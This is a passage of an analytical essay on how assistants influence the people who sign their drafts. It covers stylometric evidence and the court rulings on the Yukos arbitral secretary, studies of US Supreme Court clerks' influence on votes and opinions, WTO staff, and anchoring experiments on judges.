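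Even a low error rate can distort an estimate of how much someone wrote. Suppose an assistant wrote 20 of the 100 passages in an award, and a method recognises 90% of the assistant's passages but wrongly attributes 10% of everyone else's to the assistant. It will attribute 18 passages to the assistant correctly and 8 wrongly. The resulting estimate of 26% is fairly close to the truth, but someone else wrote almost a third of the passages counted. Anyone who claims that the assistant wrote a particular paragraph, or that an AI wrote it, as the losing party did in the American case *LaPaglia v. Valve*, has to allow for such errors.

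Joint writing is harder to attribute. If a secretary drafts a paragraph, one arbitrator rewrites half of it and another adds a sentence, the paragraph has no single author for the method to find. The error rate from step 4 doesn't help much, because the analyst usually measures it on texts by one person, and it may be far higher on texts that several people have revised.

Editing can also separate the style of a passage from its content. If an arbitrator rewrites every sentence of a secretary's draft but keeps the whole argument, stylometry will point to the arbitrator. It will point to the secretary if the arbitrator dictates the argument and the secretary chooses the words. In both cases, the result may correctly identify who wrote the text but mislead readers about whose reasoning it contains.

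### What the linguists found

Russia hired Carole Chaski, an American forensic linguist, and Walter Daelemans, a Belgian computational linguist. Each separately compared chapters IX, X and XII of the final award with earlier writings by Valasek and the three arbitrators. Those chapters dealt with Russia's remaining preliminary objections, its liability, and the amount it had to pay.

Both experts said they were more than 95% certain that Valasek had written a large part of the three chapters. Chaski put his share at 60–70% or more, and Daelemans at 41% or more.

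The shareholders responded with two British forensic linguists, Malcolm Coulthard and Tim Grant. They argued that the awards were the joint work of several people, so Chaski's and Daelemans's methods could not precisely identify who had written which passage. The shareholders also pointed out that Chaski and Daelemans disagreed about which parts they could confidently attribute to Valasek.

Both percentages are minimums, so Chaski and Daelemans would both be right if Valasek wrote three quarters of the text. Their disagreement over particular passages could be more damaging. If Chaski was sure who wrote a passage and Daelemans was undecided, Daelemans may have been more cautious. But if they confidently attributed the same passage to different people, at least one of them was overconfident, and the figure of 95% is hard to accept as stated.

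Valasek fairly likely drafted substantial parts of the award, though the exact percentages are much less reliable. Two experts working separately both found a great deal of Valasek's writing in the text, and his hours left plenty of time for drafting. The barristers Rainey and Sharma went too far in dismissing the whole analysis as "ultimately a sterile exercise" for a long award with many redrafts and several authors. Revision makes it difficult to assign individual paragraphs, but it would not necessarily hide the habits of someone who had drafted most of a chapter.

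### Authorship without decision

In February 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal rejected Russia's complaint about Valasek and shared some of the shareholders' doubts about the linguistic evidence. Russia's side had suggested that when several people decide a case, one of them usually writes the text and the others at most propose a few cuts or additions. The judges, who write joint decisions themselves, said this was often untrue.

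The court assumed, without settling the argument between the linguists, that Valasek had contributed heavily to the three chapters by supplying drafts that the arbitrators then used in whole or in part. Russia still lost, because the court held that this drafting did not show who had made the decisions.

The court gave two main reasons. First, a linguist may be able to tell who wrote a text, but not whether that person wrote it "on his own authority or on the instructions" of someone else (translation quoted by Puertas and Álvarez). Second, no one outside the tribunal knew the order of events. If the arbitrators had decided before Valasek delivered his drafts, the drafts could not have influenced their decisions.

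This reasoning is right about the main questions in the case. Three arbitrators can agree in a meeting that Russia expropriated Yukos and then ask an assistant to write up their reasons. It is less convincing about the many smaller questions in an award with more than 1,800 numbered paragraphs. The tribunal had to choose between methods of valuing the company, decide which of an expert's corrections to accept, and estimate the dividends shareholders would have received. Some conclusions like these may only take shape during drafting, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether the decision or the draft came first.

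Russia had argued that an assistant could perhaps write memos summarizing the facts and the law, but that only the arbitrators could write the decisive parts of an award. The court did not think this boundary was clear. Much of the Yukos award consists of summaries of each side's case, and memos that even Russia might have accepted could have become the basis of whole passages. The court also rejected Russia's claim that organizing and summarizing the material should have taken only a fraction of the time spent deciding the case. It thought that this work could take a very long time with such an enormous file.

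The judges admitted that an assistant's drafts can be slanted or incomplete, even when the arbitrators have given detailed instructions, but said that the arbitrators were responsible for checking for this. The deciding fact was that the arbitrators had accepted responsibility for the text, with or without changes. Russia had not alleged that they adopted the drafts blindly, perhaps because it had no record of how they had reviewed them.

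Russia had offered to call Valasek and its two linguists as witnesses. The court saw no need to hear them on who wrote the chapters, because it had already assumed that Russia was right about that. It also refused to hear them on whether Valasek had contributed to the decisions, partly because Russia had not given enough facts to support that claim. Outside the tribunal, Valasek was the person most likely to know those facts, but Russia could not question him without already having some of them.

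The law also favoured the tribunal. The arbitration followed the rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which did not specify what an assistant may draft. The court found no unwritten rule against an assistant drafting parts of an award either. It left the matter to the tribunal's discretion, provided that the parties had not agreed otherwise and the arbitrators made the decisions themselves, "without the influence of third parties". Taken literally, this last condition is very strict, because a slanted draft influences its reader even if the reader checks it. But the court would set the awards aside only for a serious breach of the tribunal's mandate. Here, that required showing that the arbitrators had delegated substantive decisions to Valasek or had given him final responsibility for part of the award. An assistant could influence an award a great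 deal without either of these happening.

The court also said that if the tribunal had introduced Valasek only as an assistant and contact person, as Russia said, it had failed to inform the parties fully about the nature of his work. But the court did not consider this serious enough to justify setting the awards aside.

Russia therefore did surprisingly well on two of the three questions in these disputes. The court assumed that Valasek had written much of the text and accepted that, on Russia's account, the parties had not been properly told. But it upheld the awards because Russia could not show that Valasek had made the decision.

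### The appeals

Russia appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Vlas (2021), the Advocate General who advised the court independently, thought the complaint about Valasek should fail. He found no agreement among legal writers on whether secretaries may draft the substance of an award. Some accepted it if the tribunal gave instructions and reviewed the result, while others thought the arbitrators must give the reasons in their own words. One writer would allow it only for tribunals without lawyers. That exception is odd given *Sacheri v Robotto*, where the Italian court thought the arbitrators could not check their lawyer's work because they had no legal training.

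Vlas concluded that no generally accepted rule forbids a secretary from drafting substantive parts of an award. A challenger therefore has to prove something more, for example that the tribunal adopted the text blindly or that the secretary took an unacceptable part in the decision. He conceded that this is never easy, but thought the burden was fair because the accusation is so serious and because courts should be reluctant to set awards aside on this ground. The seriousness of the accusation is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but a weaker reason to leave the accuser with no practical way of obtaining it.

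Russia had also argued that Valasek had in effect been a fourth arbitrator, although Dutch law requires an odd number. The Court of Appeal had answered that only the three appointed arbitrators signed the awards. Russia objected that if signatures were enough, arbitrators could leave an entire award to a secretary and prove that they had done their job by signing it. Vlas agreed that signatures alone do not show that the arbitrators decided the case personally. They are evidence of who the arbitrators were, and so of whether the tribunal had the right number of members. The burden of proof still lay with Russia.

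On 5 November 2021, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands sent one issue, an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. It rejected everything else, including the complaint that the tribunal had not kept to its mandate. The court's *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021) confirms that this made the Hague court's ruling on the mandate final. That ended the complaint about Valasek, although the dispute over the awards continued for another four years.

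| Date | Court | Result for the awards | Complaint about the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Hague District Court | Set aside, for lack of a valid arbitration agreement | Not the basis of the ruling |
| February 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Reinstated | Rejected |
| November 2021 | Supreme Court | Fraud allegation sent to Amsterdam | Rejection became final |
| February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Fraud allegation rejected | No longer at issue |
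| October 2025 | Supreme Court | Russia's last appeal dismissed | No longer at issue |

Russia's fraud allegation, which was unrelated to Valasek's drafting, was that the shareholders had made false statements, withheld documents and secretly paid a witness. The Amsterdam court held that Russia had raised this too late, and added that the allegation would have failed anyway. Wilts (2025), in *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed about the delay and did not examine the alleged fraud itself. In January 2026 the shareholders were still trying to collect the money and were arguing about enforcement in the High Court of England and Wales.

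### Secret deliberations

Some records would have been far more useful to Russia than stylometry. Valasek's time sheets might have shown how long he spent on drafting. His emails with the arbitrators could have shown whether they gave him conclusions to write up or asked him what he thought. Dated drafts and the arbitrators' notes might have shown whether the arbitrators reached their decision before the text was written. But tribunals keep such records confidential.

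P had tried to get similar records in England, but in a separate 2017 ruling Popplewell refused to order the two co-arbitrators to disclose the tribunal's communications with its secretary.

There are good reasons to keep deliberations secret. Arbitrators need to try out arguments, hear colleagues' objections and change their minds, and they would be more guarded if the losing side could later read every message. Secrecy also protects their independence from the parties who nominated them. A company that could read the deliberations would learn whether the arbitrator it nominated had taken its side, and might remember this when making its next nomination. And because almost any long exchange between three people contains a remark that looks bad out of context, many more losing parties would go to court if they could obtain these exchanges.

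These reasons apply much more strongly to an email about the merits than to a summary of an assistant's hours. The PCA refused to provide even the summary. Russia argued that this refusal showed Valasek had taken part in the deliberations, since a description of his work couldn't otherwise reveal them. The Court of Appeal was right to reject that inference. A list of the legal questions that an assistant researched could reveal what the arbitrators considered important, even if the assistant never attended a meeting. But the tribunal could have given only the hours spent on research, summaries and drafting, which seems unlikely to have done any harm. Puertas and Álvarez likewise doubt that secrecy is a compelling reason to withhold a general description of a secretary's functions.

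Such a breakdown would have shown the parties what kind of help the tribunal had used and let Russia ask more specific questions. It would not have settled the case, because a thousand hours of drafting could have been done with careful instructions from the arbitrators or with none.

Rainey and Sharma accept that the facts a challenger needs may be "virtually impossible to expose" because deliberations are confidential, but they don't think this justifies challenges based on inference. They think parties worried about secretaries should agree on the secretary's role in advance or choose rules that define it. An agreement that Valasek must not draft the reasons would have made his drafting a clear breach, but Russia would still have had to prove that he drafted them, and the records would have been just as secret.

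A failed challenge can be weak evidence that the arbitrators decided the case themselves. Suppose losing parties challenge 100 awards, and a secretary really decided 10 of those cases. Because the challengers have little access to the evidence, they prove it in only one. If courts never uphold a false complaint, the other 99 challenges fail, including 9 in which the complaint was true. The chance that a secretary decided any given case was 10% before the courts ruled, and it is still about 9% after a challenge fails. These numbers are invented, but a failed challenge barely changes the probability whenever true complaints are nearly as likely to fail as false ones.

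A failed challenge shows even less about influence that falls short of delegation, because a court can uphold an award without denying that such influence existed. The Hague judges found that Russia had not proved that Valasek's drafts changed the arbitrators' views, and that drafting alone was not a serious breach. They did not find that the drafts had left those views unchanged. The secrecy of the records is not evidence against Valasek either, because tribunals would keep the same records secret if he had written every word on precise instructions.

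### Studying many awards at once

Stylometry may be more useful for studying arbitration in general than for proving a case against one tribunal. In *Computational Stylometry* (2020), Malcolm Langford, Daniel Behn and Runar Lie applied it to awards in disputes between investors and states. Researchers have also used writing style to study the role of staff at national courts and the World Trade Organization. Investment awards suit this kind of research because many are public, unlike most commercial awards.

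With a large enough sample, a researcher could compare awards from cases where the same arbitrator presided but the secretary differed. If the style changed whenever the secretary did, the secretaries were probably doing much of the writing. Misattributing an occasional passage would matter less, because the researcher would be looking for a pattern across many awards and would not need to accuse anyone in particular. The only confidential information needed would be the secretaries' names.

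Proving who wrote a decision would still not show whether the secretary influenced it. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare results, for example by checking whether investors win more often before the same arbitrator when a particular secretary assists. But arbitrators choose their secretaries, and may pick a tax specialist for a tax dispute or a more experienced lawyer for a difficult case. A difference in results might therefore come from the cases rather than the secretary.

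## How much law clerks and court staff influence decisions

The Hague judges could not tell whether Valasek's drafts had changed the arbitrators' minds, because they could not rerun the case with a different assistant. The US Supreme Court comes closer to allowing that comparison. Its justices often serve for decades but normally replace their law clerks every year, and the court publishes their votes, so researchers can check whether a justice votes differently with different clerks.

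### Rehnquist's complaint

In 1957 William Rehnquist, then a young lawyer in Phoenix, wrote a magazine article about the clerks he had known while working for Justice Robert Jackson. Most were on the left, he wrote, and had "extreme solicitude for the claims of Communists and other criminal defendants" (quoted in Liptak 2008, *Influence on the Supreme Court Bench Could Be an Inside Job*). Clerks summarized petitions for certiorari, in which losing parties ask the Supreme Court to hear their case, and Rehnquist suspected liberal clerks of unintentionally slanting the summaries they gave the justices.

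He did not extend the accusation to cases that the Court had agreed to hear. He thought one could immediately dismiss the idea of the clerk as a "legal Rasputin" in those cases, a reference to the faith healer whom many Russians blamed for controlling their last tsar. He found it unreasonable to suppose that an eminent lawyer would "consciously abandon his own views" because a recent graduate told him to. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) opens with this passage and tests its claim.

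The word "consciously" makes Rehnquist's claim easier to defend but less reassuring. A justice who reads a slanted summary can change sides without consciously abandoning anything, which is what Rehnquist feared would happen with petitions. Clerks also write memos about the cases the Court hears, and he gave no good reason to think those memos were safer.

Other former clerks objected to the article, and Rehnquist conceded that only a thorough and impartial study could settle the matter. He kept worrying about clerks during his more than 30 years on the Court, 19 of them as chief justice. Most of the justices had begun to share the work on petitions, with one clerk writing a memo on each petition for the whole group. In 1996 Rehnquist heard that clerks were swapping petitions and ordered them to stop, presumably to prevent a clerk with strong views from picking a politically charged case.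 Justice Harry Blackmun had his staff mark each memo with the name of the judge its author had worked for before.

By then clerks were also writing most of the Court's opinions. According to *Judicial Ghostwriting* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011), Rehnquist said that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost all cases and that he sometimes published it "relatively unchanged". He still insisted that a justice must control both the outcome and the explanation for it. The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court* describes Artemus Ward and David Weiden's interviews for a book on the subject. One clerk from the 1990s told them that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor never revised his drafts. Ward and Weiden admit that former clerks may exaggerate their own importance.

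The evidence on Blackmun is better because his papers became public in 2004. After reading them, the historian Garrow (2005) concluded in *The Brains Behind Blackmun* that Blackmun had given clerks more control over his thinking and writing than any other justice in memory. But one justice's papers can't show how often clerks change votes across the Court.

### Clerks' politics and justices' votes

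The first systematic attempt to measure clerks' influence on decisions was Peppers and Zorn's *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2008). They wrote to about 1,000 people who had clerked at the Court between 1940 and 2004 and asked which party had been closer to their views during the clerkship. Of the 532 who named a party, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. For clerks who did not answer, they predicted the party from facts such as the clerk's gender, law school and justice. They then compared the share of Republicans among each justice's clerks with that justice's votes from 1953 to 2005, which an existing database classified as liberal or conservative.

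They estimated that a justice in the middle of the ideological scale had a 39% chance of casting a liberal vote with only Republican clerks, and a 52% chance with only Democratic ones. Moving from the most conservative justice to the most liberal raised the chance from 34% to 62%. By these estimates, the clerks' politics mattered almost half as much as the justice's own.

That seems too high, because justices choose their clerks. Peppers and Zorn found that the most conservative justices had about a 51% chance of picking a Republican, compared with 12% for the most liberal. If each justice's views stayed the same, researchers could largely correct for this by comparing justices with similar views. But a justice who slowly becomes more liberal over twenty years will cast more liberal votes and hire more liberal clerks towards the end, and the clerks will seem to have caused a change that came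 from the justice.

Peppers and Zorn acknowledged this problem, but their main estimate does not solve it because it measures each justice's ideology only once, at the start of the job. With that measure, a change from all-Democratic to all-Republican clerks lowered the odds of a liberal vote by 40%. When they used a measure that follows a justice's votes over time, the reduction was about 25%. This estimate could be too low, because any votes that clerks influenced would count as part of the justice's own ideology.

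Peppers had written in an earlier book that clerks do not unduly influence votes, since justices know more law and have more experience than their clerks. According to the History News Network (2006), he saw the clerk as an extra set of eyes and ears. The later finding doesn't refute that view, because a clerk who notices a decisive fact in the record may change a justice's vote for a good reason.

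### The timing of clerkships

Bonica and four co-authors had a better way to separate a clerk's influence from a justice's choice of clerk. They measured clerks' politics from their political donations, which US law makes public. Their scale places candidates near each other if they share many donors, and donors according to the candidates they support. The average American donor scores 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores are more conservative. They found donations for 72% of the 1,599 people who clerked at the Court between 1960 and 2009. The average clerk scored −0.5, slightly to the right of Bill Clinton.

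The new method relied on the fact that justices hire clerks well before they start. In a survey of former clerks, the average gap was ten months. A justice's new clerks therefore reflect what the justice thought last year, and the researchers could compare changes from one term to the next:

change in conservative votes = β × change in clerks' ideology + justice's long-term trend + new change in the justice's views

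Here β is the clerks' influence. The estimate is sound as long as the new change in the justice's views is unrelated to the change in clerks. That is plausible because the justice chose the clerks before the views changed, and so could hardly have picked them to match. The method would fail if justices could foresee how their views were about to shift.

Clerks who were one point more conservative on the donation scale raised the justice's share of conservative votes by about 1 percentage point. The average justice's most conservative group of clerks was 1.96 points more conservative than the most liberal group, a difference that raised the share by about 2 percentage points. Since justices voted conservatively 47% of the time, that is about 4% more conservative votes, or roughly three more per term for a justice in the sample, who cast about 150 votes.

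The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from just under 1% to almost 8%. It is probably also too low, because the researchers often knew the politics of only some of a justice's clerks. When they simulated this missing data, a true effect twice the estimate produced the result they observed.

Two further checks make it more likely that clerks caused the difference. If justices' changing views explained both the votes and the hiring, the votes should start to shift before the new clerks arrive and stay shifted after they leave. Bonica and colleagues looked at the two terms before and the two terms after each clerkship and found no clear shift in any of those terms. They also repeated the analysis using only cases argued from January onwards, when most justices had already hired the next year's clerks. The estimate was still 1 percentage point, though less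 certain because there were fewer cases.

The effect varies widely between cases. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how many percentage points a one-point increase in clerks' conservatism added to a justice's conservative vote share.

| Type of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
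| Rated "major" by *Congressional Quarterly* | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

Bonica and colleagues report the larger effects as 17% more conservative votes in high-profile cases, 22% more in legally significant cases and 12% more in cases that divided the justices. These percentages seem to measure the difference from other cases. For divided cases alone, the coefficients imply an effect of about 9%.

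Clerks apparently had a considerable effect on votes in the cases people care about most, but almost none in most cases. Rehnquist thought that clerks might influence which cases the Court heard but not how it decided them. The evidence on votes is against him, although a shift of three votes in a term is far from clerks controlling the justices.

### Persuasion or delegation?

A clerk could influence a justice's vote by arguing well or by doing work that the justice does not check. Bonica and colleagues call these routes persuasion and delegation, and think their results fit persuasion better. The effect of clerks' politics was concentrated in prominent and important cases, which justices have every reason to follow closely. If justices were leaving decisions to clerks, they would presumably do so in dull cases, and the effect would be largest there. Clerks also have more reason to argue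 with the justice about abortion than about a minor point of procedure.

Dull cases may be easy, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If the law clearly favours one side, a clerk who decided the case alone would reach the same result as the justice, whatever the clerk's politics. To account for this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases in which the justices disagreed, and the results were similar.

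A more serious problem is that the study can detect influence only where liberal and conservative clerks would favor different outcomes. Suppose a justice lets clerks decide every dispute about bankruptcy procedure. Liberal and conservative clerks may have no reason to disagree about these, so replacing one group with the other would not shift the votes. The estimated effect would be zero even though the justice was delegating whole decisions. The breakdown by subject fits this possibility. The effect was largest for free speech and other First Amendment cases (3 points) and civil rights (2.4 points), and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero in any other area. The lack of an effect in minor cases is therefore weak evidence against delegation.

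The researchers' idea of delegation is also broader than the one in the arbitration cases. It covers a justice who leaves the decision to a clerk, but also one who only relies on the clerk's account of the briefs. A justice would be unlikely to leave a landmark case entirely to a clerk. It is much more plausible that a justice would rely on a clerk's account, because landmark cases tend to come with more briefs than one person can comfortably read. The clerk who summarizes them may also care deeply about the result. Clerks' influence would then be greatest in important cases, as the researchers found, even if no clerk ever openly argued for a result.

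Bonica and colleagues also tested whether clerks had more influence on justices who let them write first drafts. The estimated effect was 1.7 percentage points larger for those justices, a difference bigger than the study's average effect. However, the standard error was 1.8 points, so the true difference could be zero or several times the average effect. The researchers also could not tell whether clerks had more influence on justices whose writing style varied more from year to year, a possible sign that clerks were doing the writing. These tests are too imprecise to show whether delegating the drafting increases clerks' influence.

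In most cases the draft probably does not determine the vote, because the justices vote at a private conference before anyone writes the opinion. An exception was *Sanders v. United States* (1963), in which Justice William Brennan asked his clerk Richard Posner, later a well-known judge, to draft the opinion. According to Bonica and colleagues, Posner apparently misunderstood the instructions and argued for the opposite result. Brennan and the other justices found the draft so convincing that they changed their votes.

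This is hard to call delegation, since Brennan had told Posner what to write and the justices judged the result for themselves. Popplewell would presumably say that they had exercised independent judgment. But Posner misunderstood his instructions, and his mistake reversed the outcome even though the justices had already heard the case and voted. If he had understood, they would probably have signed an opinion for the other side and felt just as sure of it.

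Bonica and colleagues find persuasion less troubling than delegation, because a persuaded justice still makes the decision. This is reasonable if the clerk gave a fair account of both sides. If the account was slanted, the justice may have weighed the arguments carefully and still not had a fair chance to reject the clerk's view. Researchers can't tell from the votes which kind of persuasion occurred. Peppers and Zorn were more cautious about their own results, saying they could not tell whether the influence came from open debate or from deceptive memos.

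The evidence suggests that clerks have a modest effect on justices' votes, mainly in close and important cases. Justices probably don't routinely let clerks decide those cases. It is still unclear whether clerks influence votes mostly by arguing with the justices or mostly by shaping what the justices read.

### Clerks' style in judges' opinions

Other researchers have applied stylometry to the opinions themselves, to find out how much of the writing clerks do.

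Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002), in *Ghostwriters on the court?*, analysed the first drafts that Justices Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall sent to their colleagues in the 1985 term. Powell worked on each opinion with several clerks, while Marshall was known for leaving most of the writing to a single clerk. Individual clerks' styles were easier to recognize in Marshall's drafts. Rosenthal and Yoon pointed out that this might reflect how much the clerks worked with each other rather than how much the justice relied on them. If several clerks revise each other's work, their individual styles could be hard to recognize even when the justice wrote none of the draft.

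Rosenthal and Yoon tried to avoid the need for drafts, which justices usually keep private. They reasoned that someone who writes alone should have a steadier style than someone who signs the work of different clerks every year. They collected the Court's signed majority opinions from its whole history and counted 63 common words, such as "the", "which" and "not". For each word in each opinion, they compared the actual count with the count they would expect if the justice always used the word at the same rate:

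variability score = sum of (actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count, divided by 63 × (number of opinions − 1)

A score of 1 means the counts vary no more than chance would predict. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions by hand and gave his clerks mostly minor tasks, had the lowest score, 1.78. O'Connor scored 3.85 and Blackmun 3.70. The average rose from 2.59 under William Howard Taft in the 1920s to 3.59 under John Roberts. Rosenthal and Yoon concluded that justices were increasingly relying on clerks to write their opinions.

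The scores are much less convincing for individual justices. Rehnquist, whose clerks wrote almost all his first drafts, scored 3.01, while John Paul Stevens, who had a reputation for writing his own, scored 3.30. Nobody could have identified Rehnquist's working methods from his score. Perhaps his clerks followed a strict house style, or he edited more than he admitted. Marshall's 3.33 was also lower than the researchers expected.

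The length of the opinions causes another problem. If a writer's habits really vary from one opinion to the next, the formula gives a higher score when the opinions are longer, because small differences stand out more clearly in a longer text. For a single word, the expected score is roughly:

1 + opinion length × variance of the word's rate ÷ average rate

Suppose a justice uses "which" 10 times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between opinions. With no change in the justice's habits, the expected score is 1.8 for 2,000-word opinions and 2.6 for 4,000-word opinions. The average opinion grew from about 1,850 words under Taft to about 4,260 under Roberts. By this approximation, the extra length alone could account for the whole rise in scores. O'Connor's opinions averaged almost 4,900 words, so length may also explain some of the contrast between her and Holmes.

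Justices rely more on clerks for drafting than they did a century ago, but the best evidence is what justices and clerks have said about their work. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, also studied common words in all the Court's opinions. They found that individual justices' styles became less consistent as the role of clerks grew, and that justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices from other periods. An analyst could therefore mistake the style of a period for the work of a clerk.

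### A judge who revealed the answers

Like the linguists' reports in the Yukos case, these studies are weakened because no outsider knows who really wrote the text. Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012), in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, found a judge willing to tell them. Frank Easterbrook of the federal appeals court in Chicago wrote nearly all his own opinions, but let each clerk draft one, usually towards the end of the clerk's year. He edited these drafts before publishing them under his name.

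The researchers gathered about 1,600 of Easterbrook's opinions from 1984 to 2010. They measured rare words, common words and punctuation, and combined the results into a score for how unusual each opinion was. To test the method, they added one opinion by another judge of the same court to each year's set and ranked the set from most to least unusual. The other judge's opinion ranked at the 26th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from random guessing, and it ranked first in 8 of 26 years.

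The researchers then used the method to look for opinions that clerks had drafted, and Easterbrook told them which ones those were. On average, the method ranked the clerks' opinions at the 45th percentile, barely better than chance. After the researchers adjusted the method using half of these opinions, it ranked the other half at the 40th percentile, an improvement that could have been luck.

An outsider could therefore read an opinion drafted by a clerk and see hardly any trace of the clerk. Bodwin and colleagues attribute this to the clerks' long training and Easterbrook's heavy editing. They also cautiously suggest that clerks who learn to write like Easterbrook may have learned to think like him. That is possible, but they tested only writing style.

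The study gives a reason to distrust a negative result in disputes about authorship. If an analyst finds only the arbitrator's style in an award, the arbitrator may have written it or edited someone else's good imitation. But the study involves one unusually careful judge, and most clerks draft far more than one opinion a year, so other judges' clerks may be easier to detect.

### Staff who outlast the judges

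At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the relationship between staff and judges is almost the reverse. Governments bring trade disputes to panels, usually of three people, who serve for one case. The lawyers who assist them belong to the WTO's permanent Secretariat and may have worked on many earlier disputes. The Secretariat also proposes candidates for the panels, so the staff help choose the people who will sign their work.

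Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc compared the style of WTO rulings with other texts by panel members and by Secretariat staff. They concluded that the staff influenced the writing of panel reports more than the panel members did. As in the Yukos case, their finding does not show who made the decisions. But a panel member who is new to trade law and depends on experienced staff for both the background and the draft seems less able to resist a slanted account than a Supreme Court justice whose four clerks are recent graduates.

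### From justices to other signers

Supreme Court justices should be difficult for their clerks to influence, because they know far more law and hear from both sides and from eight colleagues before they vote. If clerks can still shift some of their votes, a drafter who knows more than the signer could probably have a larger effect. The Italian arbitrators in *Sacheri v Robotto* are an extreme example of signers who knew less than their drafter, because they could not assess their lawyer's legal reasoning at all.

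On the other hand, the Supreme Court mostly hears cases in which the law is unclear, which leaves more room for persuasion than the many easy decisions made elsewhere. In a hundred routine evaluations, the drafter and the signer may both have little reason to depart from the obvious result. The 4% is therefore less likely to apply elsewhere than the pattern that influence is greatest when a decision could reasonably go either way. An organisation that checked a random sample of its decisions could easily miss this influence, since the drafter's leanings would have made no difference to most of them.

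Judges also have protections that other signers often lack. They interview their clerks, usually choose people who share their outlook, and work beside them for a year. A justice who knows that a clerk is very liberal can read the clerk's memo with that in mind. Antonin Scalia often hired a liberal "counter-clerk" to argue with him. Co-arbitrators usually work with a secretary whom the presiding arbitrator chose, and may know almost nothing about the secretary's views. People who approve AI drafts may know even less about the AI's biases.

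Choosing like-minded clerks may also make their influence look smaller than it is. When a conservative clerk argues for the vote a conservative justice would have cast anyway, the argument has no visible effect on the votes. The same clerk, arguing just as well, might change many more votes when working for an undecided justice. A signer whose drafter has different or unknown leanings is more like the undecided justice, so the drafter could change more decisions without being more persuasive.

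Clerks leave after a year, and their effect on the justice's votes seems to end when they go. A liberal group of clerks one year can offset a conservative group in another. Permanent staff assist one panel after another, so any leanings they have could push many decisions in the same direction.

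## How a finished draft affects the person who signs it

Voting records suggest that law clerks change some of their justices' votes, but they don't show what happens when a justice reads a clerk's draft. A finished draft could replace the signer's judgment in several ways. A signer who doesn't write the reasons may never discover that they don't support the conclusion. The draft's conclusion can pull the signer's own view toward it, and the signer may not notice what the drafter left out. Careful checking can also seem like a waste of time if the text reads well and comes from someone reliable.

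### Writing as a test

In *Smart Systems* (2008), the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons. It remarked that people who judge cases often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The Supreme Court of Canada had similarly thought, in the immigration case *Baker* (1999), that writing reasons makes a decision-maker set out the issues and the reasoning clearly, which leads to a more rigorous analysis. Sheehan (2026), in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, quotes both passages to explain why arbitrators should draft their own decisions.

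American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write". In *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), Justice Anthony Kennedy set out to write a majority opinion allowing prayers at a public school graduation. He decided his draft looked wrong and switched sides, which reversed the result.

A conclusion can feel sound when nobody has had to spell out the steps behind it. In the turbine dispute, the arbitrator might be sure that the seller is liable until she has to write down when the buyer reported the fault and finds no evidence that this was in time.

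But judges are likely to remember the cases in which writing changed their minds, and nobody counts the cases in which writing out the reasons made a wrong first impression feel more solid. Skilled lawyers can also write convincing reasons for either side of a close case. In *Sanders*, Richard Posner had no trouble drafting an opinion that mistakenly argued against the result the justices had just voted for. So writing is an unreliable test, but it sometimes exposes a mistake, and a signer who only reads the reasons loses that chance to find one.

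### Anchoring

Most of the experiments on judges are about numbers. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports a study of federal magistrate judges, 167 of them according to the legal news site Above the Law. The judges read about a plaintiff seriously injured in an accident with a company's delivery truck. The company admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half did so straight away. The others first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it was allegedly worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and almost all of them rejected it. This group then awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who had not seen the motion.

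*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes several similar experiments. In one, judges imagined that they had presided over settlement talks, then set the damages. They awarded less if they had heard that the plaintiff would accept $175,000, and more if they had heard a demand for at least $10 million. The instructions reminded them that the law did not allow them to use this information.

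In another experiment, administrative law judges, who decide disputes for government agencies, set damages for a woman whose supervisor had fired her after she complained about his racist insults. She mentioned seeing a similar plaintiff win damages on a television court show. The median award was $6,250 when she did not name the amount and $50,000 when she said it was $415,300. Asking the judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect, which is also evidence against relying on written reasons to expose mistakes.

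*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In studies with a control group, an anchor moved the average decision by 0.58 standard deviations. The effect was 0.91 in studies without one, presumably because these compared people who saw a high figure with people who saw a low one. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results from many fields, found a similar average of 0.825. Journals prefer to publish positive findings, which probably inflates such averages, but the review's average remained large after correction. Numbers that people merely happened to see had little or no effect, but someone signing a draft has to consider its conclusion.

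These experiments are weaker evidence about drafts than their large effects suggest. Most participants read a short description of an invented case, whereas arbitrators may spend months on a real one. Researchers who studied videotapes of real jury deliberations concluded that earlier work had overstated the danger from lawyers' demands. Anchors can also contain useful information. A plaintiff who would accept $175,000 may not have a strong case. A secretary who has spent a week on the accounts may estimate the damages better than the arbitrator, in which case moving towards the secretary's figure could improve the award.

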